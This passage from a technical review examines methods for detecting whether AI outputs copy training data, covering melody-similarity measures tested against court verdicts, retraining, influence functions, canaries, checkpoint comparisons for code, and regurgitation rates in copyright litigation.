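Most of these accuracies are probably too high, because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on the same cases they were scoring. Savage and colleagues' cutoff was a round 50%. The best cutoff was 44.6% for Yuan and colleagues and 46.8% in an earlier study by Yuan, Oishi and colleagues (2020), which matched 12 of 17 verdicts. The samples are also small. With 40 cases, the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% is about 13 percentage points either way.

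Savage and colleagues attribute their four mismatches to circumstances other than melody. In *Selle v. Gibb*, the melodies were similar, but the plaintiff could not prove that the Bee Gees had access to his song. Another case depended on similar lyrics, and in a third, *Fantasy v. Fogerty*, John Fogerty was accused of copying his own earlier song. These explanations are plausible, but Savage and colleagues found them after they knew which cases their method had missed. They did not look for similar circumstances in the 16 cases where the method matched the court's decision.

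Park and colleagues' method has many more settings. It merges frequent runs of notes into melodic "words", turns each word into an embedding, and compares the weighted averages for the two songs. Seven weighting schemes, five vocabulary sizes and a choice of pitch, rhythm or both give over a hundred combinations. With only 17 cases, some of these could fit the verdicts well by luck. The best setting for the 17 cases used pitch alone, while the best for the 39 cases also used rhythm. The AUC was 0.94 on the 17 cases, against 0.61 for PMI, and 0.79 on the 39 cases, against 0.73. Park and colleagues also analyzed 108 of the 116 cases they collected, and report that the method did less well on these than on the two subsets.

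### What listeners heard

Juries in the United States judge similarity by ear, so Yuan and colleagues also had people compare the songs. They played the disputed parts of the original recordings to 28 listeners. Another 23 heard only the melodies, played on a piano at the same speed and in the same key, and separately read the lyrics. Everyone read instructions adapted from those given to juries, rated each pair's similarity from 1 to 5, and decided whether the second song infringed the first.

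Listeners' yes-or-no decisions agreed with the courts 57.9% of the time for full recordings, 57.5% for piano versions of the melodies and 51.5% for lyrics. Yuan and colleagues had expected the piano versions to produce the most agreement, because courts have traditionally emphasized melody. Always answering "no infringement" would have agreed 55% of the time, and listeners did lean toward that answer. Their similarity ratings were more informative, matching 83% of verdicts when averaged over the 28 people who heard full recordings and split at the best cutoff. That is three more cases than PMI matched, which is too few to show that people are better judges. Ratings based on lyrics alone did no better than chance.

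PMI agreed well with the ratings of people who heard only the melodies (a correlation of 0.77) and less well with those of people who heard the recordings (0.41). The gap was widest for George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". More than half of its notes match the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", and the judge held that Harrison had copied the song subconsciously. Yet people who heard the recordings gave the pair an average similarity rating below 2. PMI compares only the notes, so it isn't affected by differences in instruments and production, which can hide a shared melody from a listener.

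Most of the songs were American, but 48 of the 51 listeners were native speakers of Chinese. Only 11 of the 51 had substantial musical experience. Müllensiefen and Cason describe another test, with 37 listeners and 19 cases from the United States and Commonwealth countries, in which the rarity-weighted measure agreed with the courts about as well as the listeners did.

### Verdicts as a standard

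Court cases are a biased sample of song pairs. The parties usually settle when copying is obvious, and plaintiffs usually drop hopeless claims, so the cases that reach a verdict are mostly the hard ones in between. Yuan and colleagues' set includes an exception, *Harumaki Gohan v. Mori*, in which the choruses of two Japanese songs have 100% identical melodies. The publisher admitted infringement and fired the songwriter without a ruling. At the other extreme, a suit over Lady Gaga's "Judas" failed, and the song had almost nothing in common with the plaintiff's "Juda" except the title. In the 2020 study, listeners were nearly always right about randomly paired songs, but agreed with the courts on only 50% to 60% of disputed pairs. Accuracy on verdicts therefore understates how well a measure can tell an obvious copy from an unrelated song.

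Court decisions are also about infringement, which is a different question from whether one song is derived from another. A defendant who never heard the plaintiff's song does not infringe, however similar the melodies are, which is why Andrew Lloyd Webber won *Repp v. Webber*. In *Vargas v. Pfizer*, a television commercial had nearly the same drum pattern as the plaintiff's track, but the judge dismissed the case because the plaintiff could not rule out independent creation. A defendant who did copy can still win if the copied part is too commonplace to protect. A score that predicted every verdict correctly would therefore still be wrong about copying in some cases.

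Yuan and colleagues also excluded disputes in which two songs resembled each other because both resembled a work in the public domain. Their selection therefore leaves out one of the main alternatives to copying, a common source, as with the two nursery rhymes. No similarity measure can be expected to identify such cases without a search for earlier music.

Another problem with a cutoff is that unrelated melodies can reach it by chance, as the "Blurred Lines" case shows. In 2018 an appeals court upheld a jury's finding that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams had infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". The phrase that the Gaye family's expert emphasized has a PMI of 45%, right at Yuan and colleagues' cutoff. They calculate that two random melodies from the same scales would match at least that well about one time in five, so a search of 10,000 unrelated phrases of this length would produce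 about 2,000 matches at least as good. Such chance matches matter little in a lawsuit about two named songs, but they are a serious problem when someone searches a whole training set for the source of a generated melody.

### Families of folk tunes

Folk music offers a standard that does not depend on lawsuits. Players learn tunes by ear and change them, by mistake or on purpose, and scholars and players group variants that descend from the same tune into families. McBride and Fitch tested whether they could recover these families from pitch sequences alone in two large collections, one of Irish dance tunes from the website The Session and one of Dutch songs from the Meertens Institute.

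They used MMseqs2, a program for searching protein sequences. It first discards pairs that are unlikely to match, then scores the rest by the percentage of identical notes. Among the pairs that passed the first step, the AUC was 0.99 for the Irish tunes and 0.97 for the Dutch songs. But the first step also discarded many related pairs, so the program found only 71% of the related Irish pairs and 42% of the Dutch ones. If it also removed nearly all the unrelated pairs, the AUC over all pairs would be about 0.86 for the Irish tunes and 0.71 for the Dutch songs.

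In these collections, a low pitch identity was therefore weak evidence against a shared origin, while a high one was strong evidence for it. However, people assign tunes to families partly because the melodies sound alike, so the labels are not fully independent of what the program measures. Tunes in the same family also share an ancestor, so a correct match does not show that either came from the other.

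How related tunes differ may also help identify copies. McBride and Fitch developed a second method that aligns tunes by beat and applied it to about 40,000 variants of Irish tunes. The first and fifth notes of the scale, which are the most frequent, changed least, and a changed note usually moved to a neighbor in the scale. Notes on strong beats changed less than those on weak ones. A score that accounted for these patterns would treat a few changed notes on weak beats as normal variation. However, a music model may not alter melodies the way Irish musicians do.

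### Measures for music models

Testing music models is also difficult because many of them produce audio, with no notes to compare. Courts can listen to the songs, and in a case over the music generator Suno, a Munich court analyzed six songs itself, but researchers checking thousands of outputs need a program.

MiRA (Music Replication Assessment) uses several similarity measures to compare raw audio. *MelodySim* (Lu, Geist and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiRA's developers tested it by inserting part of one track at a random point in another. The embedding-based measures were the most sensitive and robust. Because every copy was exact, the results do not show whether MiRA would detect a melody that a model had reproduced with different instruments.

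Lu and colleagues tried to cover that case. They started from 1,568 songs stored as notes and made three variations of each. A program identified the melody and left it nearly intact while changing instruments, muting some accompanying tracks, splitting long notes in two and breaking chords into separate notes. It also shifted the whole piece by up to four semitones and changed its speed by up to 10%. They then trained a neural network to recognize ten-second segments from versions of the same song, and report high accuracy on held-out songs.

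The network may have learned to recognize something other than melody, such as chord progressions. In this training data, versions of the same song share a bass line and most of their chords as well as a tune, while segments from different songs usually share none of these. A network could therefore do well by matching chords, even though thousands of pop songs share the same progressions. A fairer test would include different melodies over the same chords.

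The rule for whole songs can also miss short copied passages. Lu and colleagues call two pieces plagiarized when more than 20% of the segments in each match the other. In *Hawkes & Sons v. Paramount*, a British case from 1934 that Park and colleagues cite, copying 20 seconds of a four-minute work was enough for infringement. That is about two segments out of 24, or 8%, well below the 20% threshold.

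*SSIMuse* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares notes instead of audio and can handle several notes at once. It represents music as a grid of time and pitch, with 16 time steps per bar, and marks the cells where a note is sounding. The score is based on the Jaccard similarity of the marked cells. In the second bar of the nursery rhymes, "little star" and "have you any wool" share 12 of the 20 cells marked in either, a score of 0.6, while the first bars are identical and score 1. The program tries shifts in time, transpositions and 17 changes of speed, and keeps the best score after a penalty for large adjustments.

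Ji and colleagues copied passages of one to eight bars into unrelated 16-bar clips, some at a different speed, and compared the scores with those of 4,000 pairs without copying. SSIMuse had a higher AUC than the three other methods at every speed they compared. Real disputes were harder for SSIMuse, which ranked the right original first for 23 of 29 plagiarized melodies, with 29 possible originals to choose from. BMM-Det, an older detector for single melodies, did so for 24. On 18 songs that courts had found to infringe, with 39 candidates for each, SSIMuse found the original for 9 and BMM-Det for 8. Finding only half among 39 candidates is a poor result, since a training set may hold many thousands of songs. The candidates in the real cases also always included the original, so these tests did not measure how often SSIMuse would wrongly flag a song that copied nothing.

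### The closest song and the next closest

Instead of relying on a fixed cutoff, one can ask whether an output is much closer to one training song than to any other. Ou and Wang (2025), in *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM*, used this check on a model that generates complete songs as notes. They measured the edit distance, relative to length, between the melody of each generated song and every melody in the training set. If d1 is the distance to the closest and d2 the distance to the second closest, they count the song as memorized when

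d1 / d2 < 1/3

If an output is 0.1 from the nearest training song and 0.8 from the second nearest, the ratio is 0.125 and the check flags it. If the distances are 0.5 and 0.6, the ratio is 0.83 and the check does not flag it. An output built from stock phrases will usually be about equally far from several songs, so the ratio partly corrects for the similarity that all songs in a genre share.

Ou and Wang trained their model on about 800 pop songs and tested 20 generated songs from each version. The check flagged none from the version they recommend. It flagged 20% from a version that used longer numerical descriptions of each bar, and 55% after further training. It also flagged one of 20 real songs. With only 20 outputs, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

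The check fails when the training set contains two recordings of the same song. If the model reproduces that song, d1 and d2 are both tiny and their ratio is close to 1, so the output is classified as original. As with the definition of derived output, the remedy is to group versions of a song before comparing. The flagged real song may have had another version in the collection. Transposition is also a problem because Ou and Wang's melody sequences record absolute pitches. If the model copied a tune but moved it up by one semitone, every pitch would differ.

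### Splitting likeness into rhythm, harmony and timbre

Music copyright cases often depend on which aspect of a song someone copied, and a single score cannot show that. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) examines rhythm, harmony and timbre separately in the training songs that an attribution method selects. Attribution methods estimate how much each training example influenced an output, usually from how training on the example would change the model's parameters. For each output, ARIA takes the 300 training tracks with the highest estimates and measures how much they resemble each other in each aspect, compared with 200 random groups of the same size. If the selected tracks are unusually alike in timbre, the method may be detecting an influence on timbre.

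ARIA does not compare the output with any training track. For audio, it also leaves out melody, because reliably extracting a melody from a full mix is still an unsolved problem. Omitting melody is a serious gap for copyright disputes, because courts have traditionally emphasized it.

Its more useful part may be a test of whether an attribution method's rankings depend on the output at all. Some methods ranked the training tracks almost identically for every output. One method's scores for different outputs had an average correlation of 0.997, yet the tracks it selected were more alike in timbre than any others in the study, at almost 30 standard deviations above random groups. When Han and colleagues removed the part of the scores common to all outputs, the similarity fell to about 8 standard deviations below random groups. The original figure reflected one fixed group of tracks that happened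 to sound alike.

Han and colleagues could check these diagnostics against retraining only for a small model that generates piano music as notes. Their figures show that two of the four diagnostics ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did, although their text says all four did. The other two agreed with retraining on the best method but ranked the remaining three in a different order. Retraining the audio model would have taken too much computation, so nobody knows whether the tracks that any of the methods selected influenced its output.

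They also tested searches that rank training tracks by the similarity of their embeddings to the output, the approach that did best in MiRA's tests. Each search favored the aspects of music its embedding model had learned to represent. MERT, the audio model on which MelodySim is built, selected tracks that were alike in harmony and timbre. CLAP, which learns to match sounds with written descriptions, selected tracks that were less alike in harmony than random ones. An embedding search can find a training track worth listening to, but its ranking reflects how the embedding model represents music, regardless of what the generator learned from the track.

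## Experiments that withhold the example from training

Comparing a model with a reference model that never saw a particular training example directly tests what the model learned from that example. A similarity search can suggest a likely source for an output, but it cannot show what the model learned from that source. The comparison works for copied behavior or style as well as copied text, and it doesn't require anyone to judge how predictable the output is.

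### Retraining

The most direct way to get a reference model is to delete the example and train again from scratch. Liu and colleagues did this for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete 151,598 of the 50-token sequences they tested, so they deleted all of these at once and retrained. To check whether the sequences that could still be completed after deletion were just predictable, they also trained a model on a separate part of the same web collection. The stricter the deletion, the larger the share of these remaining sequences that the other model could also complete.

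The number of sequences a model can still complete after their exact copies are deleted from its training data depends heavily on how many near-copies remain. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model could still complete up to 40% of them. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a different model and data set, and that model completed 74.4% of the sequences, although it had never seen any of them word for word.

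Retraining once for every example in a large data set would take far too much computation. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training models on random subsets of the data and using the same models as the comparison for every example. They still had to train 400 models, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). *TRAP* describes a design that needs only two models, each trained on a different random half of the data, so that every example is in the training data of just one. The difference between the two models is correct on average, but for any single example it also includes random variation from the split and the two training runs.

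Random variation between training runs can be larger than the effect of the example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment with small networks trained on a data set about concrete. Retraining with one example removed gave results that varied a lot from run to run but hardly depended on which example was missing, so the predicted effects of removal had almost no correlation with the measured ones. The predictions became accurate only after averaging over a very large number of runs.

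Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared one pair of models trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They deleted from the second model's data the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mention only one. The second model failed on 261 facts that the first had learned. But its accuracy on the 3,221 facts tested was only 3.2 points lower, or about 103 facts, which implies that it got about 158 facts right that the first model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the multiple-choice format. With Warsaw removed from the data, for example, the model could stop choosing it over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the 261 losses may also have indirect causes. Counting the changes in the unexpected direction is an easy way to check any comparison of two models.

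### Estimating the effect of removal

Influence functions estimate what would happen if an example were removed, without retraining. For a training example z and an output q, the score is

influence = g(q) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the model's error on z, which describes how that error changes with a small change in each parameter, and g(q) is the same for the output q. H describes the curvature of the average training error, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters move. The score is large when training on z moves the parameters in a direction that also makes q more likely, especially if that movement barely raises the error on the rest of the training data.

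Influence functions work very well for simple models. Suppose a model is the mean of 100 training values, and that mean is 3. Removing a value of 6 lowers the mean by 3/99, or about 0.0303. The influence function predicts a drop of 3/100, or 0.03, without recalculating the mean.

Neural networks violate the assumptions behind this because their error surface is not a simple bowl and developers usually stop training before reaching the bottom. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the score as the model's response to giving an example slightly more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it. For a language model, H is also too large to invert, so researchers approximate it. The simplest method, GradSim, leaves H out and compares only the gradients. K-FAC and TrackStar keep simplified versions of H.

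Researchers can check these estimates by removing random parts of the training data, retraining, and correlating the predicted outputs with the retrained models' outputs. *MAGIC* (2025) reports a correlation near 1 for its method when 1% of the data is removed, and below 0.4 for earlier methods. Its accuracy falls when 20% is removed, because a linear estimate gets worse as the change gets bigger. This drop matters for a text with thousands of copies, since all of them must be removed. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test MAGIC because methods of its kind scale poorly to many outputs.

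One study tested GradSim, K-FAC and TrackStar on models trained with and without certain sentences. For each output that depended on those sentences, each method ranked a sample of about five million training sentences by influence, and its score was the share of the top ten that had the relevant property. The best method scored 86% for one grammatical pattern ("There are few cars"). For reflexives ("The boy hurt himself"), it scored only 30%, while BM25, the keyword search formula, scored 100%. For facts, the score was at most 35% on one collection and 26% on Wikipedia.

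Not all of the remaining sentences were mistakes. On Wikipedia, two thirds of K-FAC's top ten for a fact mentioned only one part of it, such as Paris without France, and these may well affect the answer. But 22% of the top ten were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a scaling step that favors very short texts. Their largest models had the GPT-2 medium architecture and were trained on 5.6 billion tokens, which is little by current standards. They cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. Influence scores can help researchers choose which examples to withhold, but they are too unreliable to replace retraining without them.

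### Planting text that exists nowhere else

Researchers can also add an example instead of removing one. They plant a canary, a piece of invented text that exists nowhere else, in the training data to see whether the model learns it. A model that reproduces a long canary did not get it from another source and is very unlikely to have produced it independently.

With canaries, researchers can also be sure of a fair comparison, which they can't be with a real document. If they generate 1,000 random strings and plant one chosen at random, it differs from the other 999 only by chance. If training on the planted string had no effect, the model would rank it first only one time in 1,000.

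In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied this design to models with one and eight billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each size they trained a standard model and one whose data also included book passages, invented biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The additions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set. Before adding an item, they deleted any matching documents from the original data, so they knew how many copies each model was trained on.

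The number of copies needed for memorization depended on how much other data was in the training set. With the same number of copies, models trained on 100 billion tokens memorized the planted text better than models trained on 500 billion. A model trained on the planted text only in the first quarter of training had forgotten it by the end, while one trained on it only in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on it throughout. So an example can be in the training data, and even be memorized for a time, without leaving anything in the finished model for an output to derive from.

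The result also depended on the measure and the prompt. After four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller collection gave the passage a significantly higher probability, but a test of whether it reproduced the passage found no effect until 16 copies. After 16 copies of a biography, the same model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt included most of the rest, but much less often if it included only the person's name.

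Planting examples takes less compute when many experiments share a training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into one run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8% of the training data, and used the published version of the same model as the reference. They found negligible interference between the experiments. In their canary experiment, strings of rare tokens were the easiest to memorize, then model-written text, then random tokens. Raising the number of copies of a rare-token canary from one to 16 doubled their measure of leakage. Because results vary this much between types of canary, canaries are a poor guide to how often a model memorizes ordinary prose or code, which usually has a lot of similar text elsewhere in the data.

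Authors can plant text without a developer's cooperation. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) describes hiding invented passages in books, then training a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on those books. Models of this size naturally memorize little, and existing methods for detecting whether a book was in the training data did not work on them. Long invented passages repeated many times could be detected with an AUC of 0.75.

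One such trap is weak evidence, because a detector with that AUC may catch fewer than 2% of copies at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But a publisher can plant many traps. If the scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, averaging the scores from 20 traps would raise the detection rate to about 88% at the same false positive rate.

Developers routinely remove duplicates from training data, which would also remove repeated traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore considers "fuzzy" traps, whose copies are slightly different versions of the same sequence. As with any membership test, detecting a trap does not show that a particular output derives from the book.

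### Using an earlier checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints, copies of a model at various points in training. If a document enters the data only in a late phase, a checkpoint from just before that phase can serve as the reference model, so no extra training is needed.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, used a before-and-after comparison to study literary style, which text matching misses. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literature and had a language model judge how similar their writing was to the originals in aspects such as narrative voice, character and plot. The models already showed some similarity before fine-tuning, and more after it. Without the first measurement, all of the similarity would have seemed to come from fine-tuning on the books.

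Comparing a model from before a phase of training with one from after it measures the effect of the whole phase. If the later model's output is more similar to one Dutch novel, the increase might come from training on other Dutch novels in that phase. Only the details of a match can connect the output to one example.

### Functions that do the same thing in different code

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, a June 2026 paper by Matthieu Meeus and colleagues at Meta, compares model checkpoints to look for copying that text matching would miss. They mainly studied the 32- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, an open model family. The reference was the checkpoint at the end of the main training phase, and the target was the checkpoint after a further phase that included a lot of code. They made similar comparisons for two other code models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

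The experiment used up to 5,000 functions from each data set, in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. The functions were 10 to 50 lines long, and a small language model had classified them as containing specific logic an owner might want to protect, such as a pricing rule. Each model received the function's first line, which gives its name and inputs, and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. The model then wrote the rest of the function, always choosing the most probable next token.

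To compare behavior, Meeus and colleagues gave each case to an AI coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. The agent set up whatever the original function needed to run, including stand-ins for databases and web services, and designed ten inputs. It ran the original and both models' versions on these inputs and recorded return values, errors, printed text, changes to data and calls to other services. Two runs matched only if all of these agreed, allowing for small rounding differences. A case counted only if the original ran on at least eight inputs, gave at least two different results, and executed at least 80% of its lines. The agent got a usable result for about 90% of functions, or 80% in Rust. A language model that wrote the inputs and setup code without an agent's repeated attempts got usable results for only 12.8% of functions in one of the Python sets.

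A function counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

1. The target's version matched the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
2. Its BLEU score against the original was below 0.75, so it was not a near-verbatim copy.
3. The reference's version matched on fewer than 80% of the inputs.

In the paper's main example, the prompt was only the first line of a function that calculates a sales commission from a city and a sales volume. The original has rates for three Bulgarian cities. They start at 5% in Sofia, 4.5% in Varna and 5.5% in Plovdiv, and rise at sales of 500, 1,000 and 10,000. The target reproduced all three sales thresholds and eleven of the twelve rates, giving Sofia's lowest rate as 5.5% instead of 5%. Its code was organized differently and had a BLEU score of only 0.26, but it matched the original on 80% of the inputs. The target is very unlikely to have arrived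 at the Bulgarian figures independently, and the reference wrote rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston instead.

The larger OLMo model functionally memorized 1.0% to 3.4% of functions, with the highest rates in C and Rust. StarCoder and CrystalCoder functionally memorized 0.3% to 0.5%. Near-verbatim copying by the target alone was about as common or rarer, at 0.3% to 1.0%.

Running the code and matching the text mostly flagged different functions. Text matching missed 92.2% of the functions flagged by running the code, and 66.9% of the functions it did flag did not behave like the original. Many of these were still copies. In one case, the target reproduced a function that looks up book ratings on Goodreads, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but replaced the original's secret access key with the name of a variable. Every input then gave a different result from the original, so the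 behavior score was zero. Others shared only standard descriptions and boilerplate with the original.

Functional memorization was associated with variety in the training data. Functions that the target model reproduced only in behavior had an average of 83 relatives in the data with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The output in those cases may derive from the whole group, so the evidence does not single out the sampled function. The commission function also had relatives with nearly the same logic.

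Some of the published examples look like programming exercises, although the instructions for choosing functions excluded those. One decides on a speeding ticket and allows drivers an extra five units of speed on their birthday, and another checks whether a ticket seller can give every customer change. Many people have written solutions to exercises like these, all with the same numbers because the exercise specifies them. The target model probably did learn these numbers from training data, but this is weaker evidence that it would leak a company's private pricing rule, which may appear there only once.

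### How well cheaper measures do

An agent takes two to five minutes to run the code for each function, so Meeus and colleagues tested whether the measures used for code clones could replace this step. They compared 4,510 Python functions from the CraneCode collection with the larger OLMo model's versions, 89 of which (1.97%) behaved like the originals. They then checked how many of those 89 each measure caught while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, or 44 functions.

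| Measure | AUC | Cases caught | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 0.82 | 26% | 23 | 44 | 34% |
| BLEU | 0.83 | 29% | 26 | 44 | 37% |
| Best embedding model | 0.82 | 30% | 27 | 44 | 38% |
| CodeBLEU | 0.83 | 34% | 30 | 44 | 40% |
| Best Llama 3.3 judge | 0.91 | 60% | 53 | 44 | 55% |
| Best judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 0.94 | 68% | 61 | 44 | 58% |

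The text measures caught 26% to 29% of the cases, and only about 35% of their flags were correct. The best language-model judge caught 68%, and about 58% of its flags were correct. False flags were common because about 50 functions behaved differently for every one that matched.

The judge does better with a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it still caught 49% of the cases, and about 91% of its flags would be correct. But that threshold depends on the four or five highest-scoring wrong answers, so the figure could easily change with another sample. The 68% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 78%.

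Performance was worse on the other data sets, where Meeus and colleagues tested only Llama as a judge. With its best prompt, Llama identified between 26% and 41% of matching functions. In C it identified 30%, but because 8.1% of the C functions behaved like the original, about 72% of the functions it flagged would be true matches.

These results measure how well each method recognizes equal behavior, not derivation. Only about half of the 89 Python functions met all three conditions for functional memorization, and in most of the others the earlier checkpoint had also written code that behaved like the original. If the judge detects both kinds equally often, only about three in ten of its flags would be cases of functional memorization. An auditor who uses a judge therefore still needs a reference model.

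### What else the later checkpoint learned

The later checkpoint was trained on a great deal of other data besides the functions being tested, so some of the apparent leakage may be better coding ability, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their Go examples, a standard method for limiting how many requests a service accepts, the earlier checkpoint got the logic wrong and the later one got it right. We would expect the same result if the model had simply become better at Go. The commission rates are much stronger evidence, because better programming skill would not supply the figures for Plovdiv.

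The later checkpoint had also learned a style. In the commission example, it began with a formatted description of the function, as the original did, while the earlier checkpoint wrote no description. The later checkpoint could have learned this habit from any other CraneCode functions, and the habit raises the text similarity scores.

The design would also lead to undercounting. Some of the code had already appeared in the main training phase, so the reference model may have memorized some functions too, and the third condition excludes any function that both models reproduce. The agents also didn't score the functions perfectly consistently. When Meeus and colleagues repeated the scoring with other agents, the correlations between the agents' scores were between 0.74 and 0.79.

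Testing functions from the same collections that the later phase left out would show how much of the increase comes from general improvement, because a rise on those functions could not be due to having seen them. Counting the functions that only the reference copied would also help. On CraneCode, the target wrote near-verbatim copies of 1.6% of functions and the reference of 1.2%, while the target alone copied 0.5%. This suggests that the reference alone copied roughly 0.1%, though rounding makes that figure very approximate. If so, about one in five of the target's apparent gains could be chance differences between the two models.

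## Searching training data for pieces of ordinary model output

A researcher who has a model's training data can give the model everyday requests and search the data for every piece of its answers. If the developer keeps the data secret, the researcher can search a large sample of the web instead. This measures how often ordinary output matches existing text. It is simpler than comparing the model with a reference model, which requires control over training or at least a checkpoint from the right moment.

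### Looking up every run of words

Training sets contain trillions of tokens, and reading all of them for every answer would take far too long. A *suffix array* makes exact lookup fast. To build one, a program takes every position in the text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the words that follow. Suppose the whole training set is "the gate at dusk the gate at dawn", which has eight words. The sorted positions are

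7, 3, 8, 4, 6, 2, 5, 1

Position 7 comes first because "at dawn" is first alphabetically. "The gate" occurs at positions 5 and 1, which are next to each other in the list, as are the positions of any repeated phrase. To find a phrase, the program checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle of the list, then repeats this with the remaining half. Doubling the training set adds one step, so about 42 steps are enough to find a phrase among 4.6 trillion tokens. Counting the neighboring positions that start with the phrase gives the number of times it occurs.

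Infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections, uses an index of this kind. OLMoTrace extends it to trace whole answers from the open OLMo models, whose training data is public. As Gurioli and colleagues describe it, OLMoTrace looks for maximal runs, which are runs of tokens that occur in the training data but would not if they were one token longer. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents containing these runs. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in an average of 4.5 seconds.

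A displayed match is certain to occur, token for token, in a training document, but the model may not have learned the text from that document. The order of the results depends on shared words, which don't measure influence. A missing match is also weak evidence that the output was not derived from training data, because a single changed word breaks a run of matching tokens in two.

### Model answers and human writing

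Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, applied this approach to commercial models and added a human baseline. They gave versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini 3,696 prompts for 15 tasks, including short stories, satire, tutorials, encyclopedia articles, news reports, reviews and essays. None of the prompts was designed to extract existing text. They then searched ten terabytes of web text, collected up to March 2022, for passages from the models' answers.

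They counted a character as reproduced if it belonged to a run of at least 50 characters that appears verbatim in the web sample. The overlap rate is the share of an answer's characters counted as reproduced. For example, a 2,000-character answer with one matching run of 60 characters and another of 140 has an overlap rate of 10%. They also discounted text that the model could have copied from the prompt.

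Average overlap rates ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Expository writing overlapped at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27%. The rates were similar in about 73,000 real user conversations with somewhat older models.

Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, and ten terabytes of text contain most common phrases of that length. Some matches were distinctive, such as GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which only a handful of web pages contain. Others were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" from a Llama model. An overlap rate of 15% therefore does not mean a model copied 15% of its answer.

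To measure how much of this overlap ordinary human writing would produce, Aerni and colleagues collected 1,000 short stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. They chose posts from May 2024 or later so that neither the web sample nor the models' training data would contain them. They had the models respond to the same prompts or review the same films. The median overlap rate for people was zero in all three groups, while the models' medians reached 7.5%.

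However, the average overlap for human film reviews was above 7% because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped the web by 80% or more, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews on other sites. We can't assume that human writing was created independently, and the median is a better baseline here because a few plagiarists hardly affect it.

Style may explain part of the gap between models and people. Reddit posts are informal, while the models' prose uses many stock phrases. When Aerni and colleagues instructed the Llama models to write text that nobody could find online, the average overlap fell from about 16% to about 6%. They also asked for news articles about real events from before and after the models' training data ended, and overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The models could not have copied coverage of the later events, so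 roughly half of the overlap for the earlier ones would probably have occurred even without coverage of them in the training data.

The longest matches are better evidence of memorization because they are too long to be chance. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a run of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code from a tutorial on setting up a web server. Aerni and colleagues examined the longest run from each of nine models, and six contained code, although the only prompts likely to produce code were requests for tutorials. Some long runs were quotations, which the models did not always attribute correctly. Telling the models to be original shortened the longest runs, but some of 600 to 700 characters remained.

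All of these models date from 2024, and later versions may behave differently. The web sample was also older than much of the models' training data, so the search would have missed copies of more recent text.

### The disputed rate in ChatGPT's logs

Aerni and colleagues counted matches with any web page, whereas the parties in the US litigation against OpenAI counted matches with the plaintiffs' own works and got far lower rates. A magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized consumer ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 through November 2024 (Anderson Kill, *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute*, 2025).

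OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched these conversations for the news publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or about one conversation in 830,000. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%, depending on the publisher or group of publishers. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words long. In a separate brief against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) reports 14 instances in the same conversations, while the book authors found 31 in a larger, overlapping sample.

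Microsoft, a defendant in the same litigation, searched the logs of its Copilot chatbot (not GitHub Copilot). *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations shared at least 16 words with the publishers' content.

| Who counted | What counted as a match | Conversations | Instances | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
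| OpenAI's expert, for news articles | "Verbatim regurgitation" | 20 million (ChatGPT) | 24 | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert, for books | "Verbatim or near-verbatim regurgitation" | 20 million (ChatGPT) | 14 | 0.00007% |
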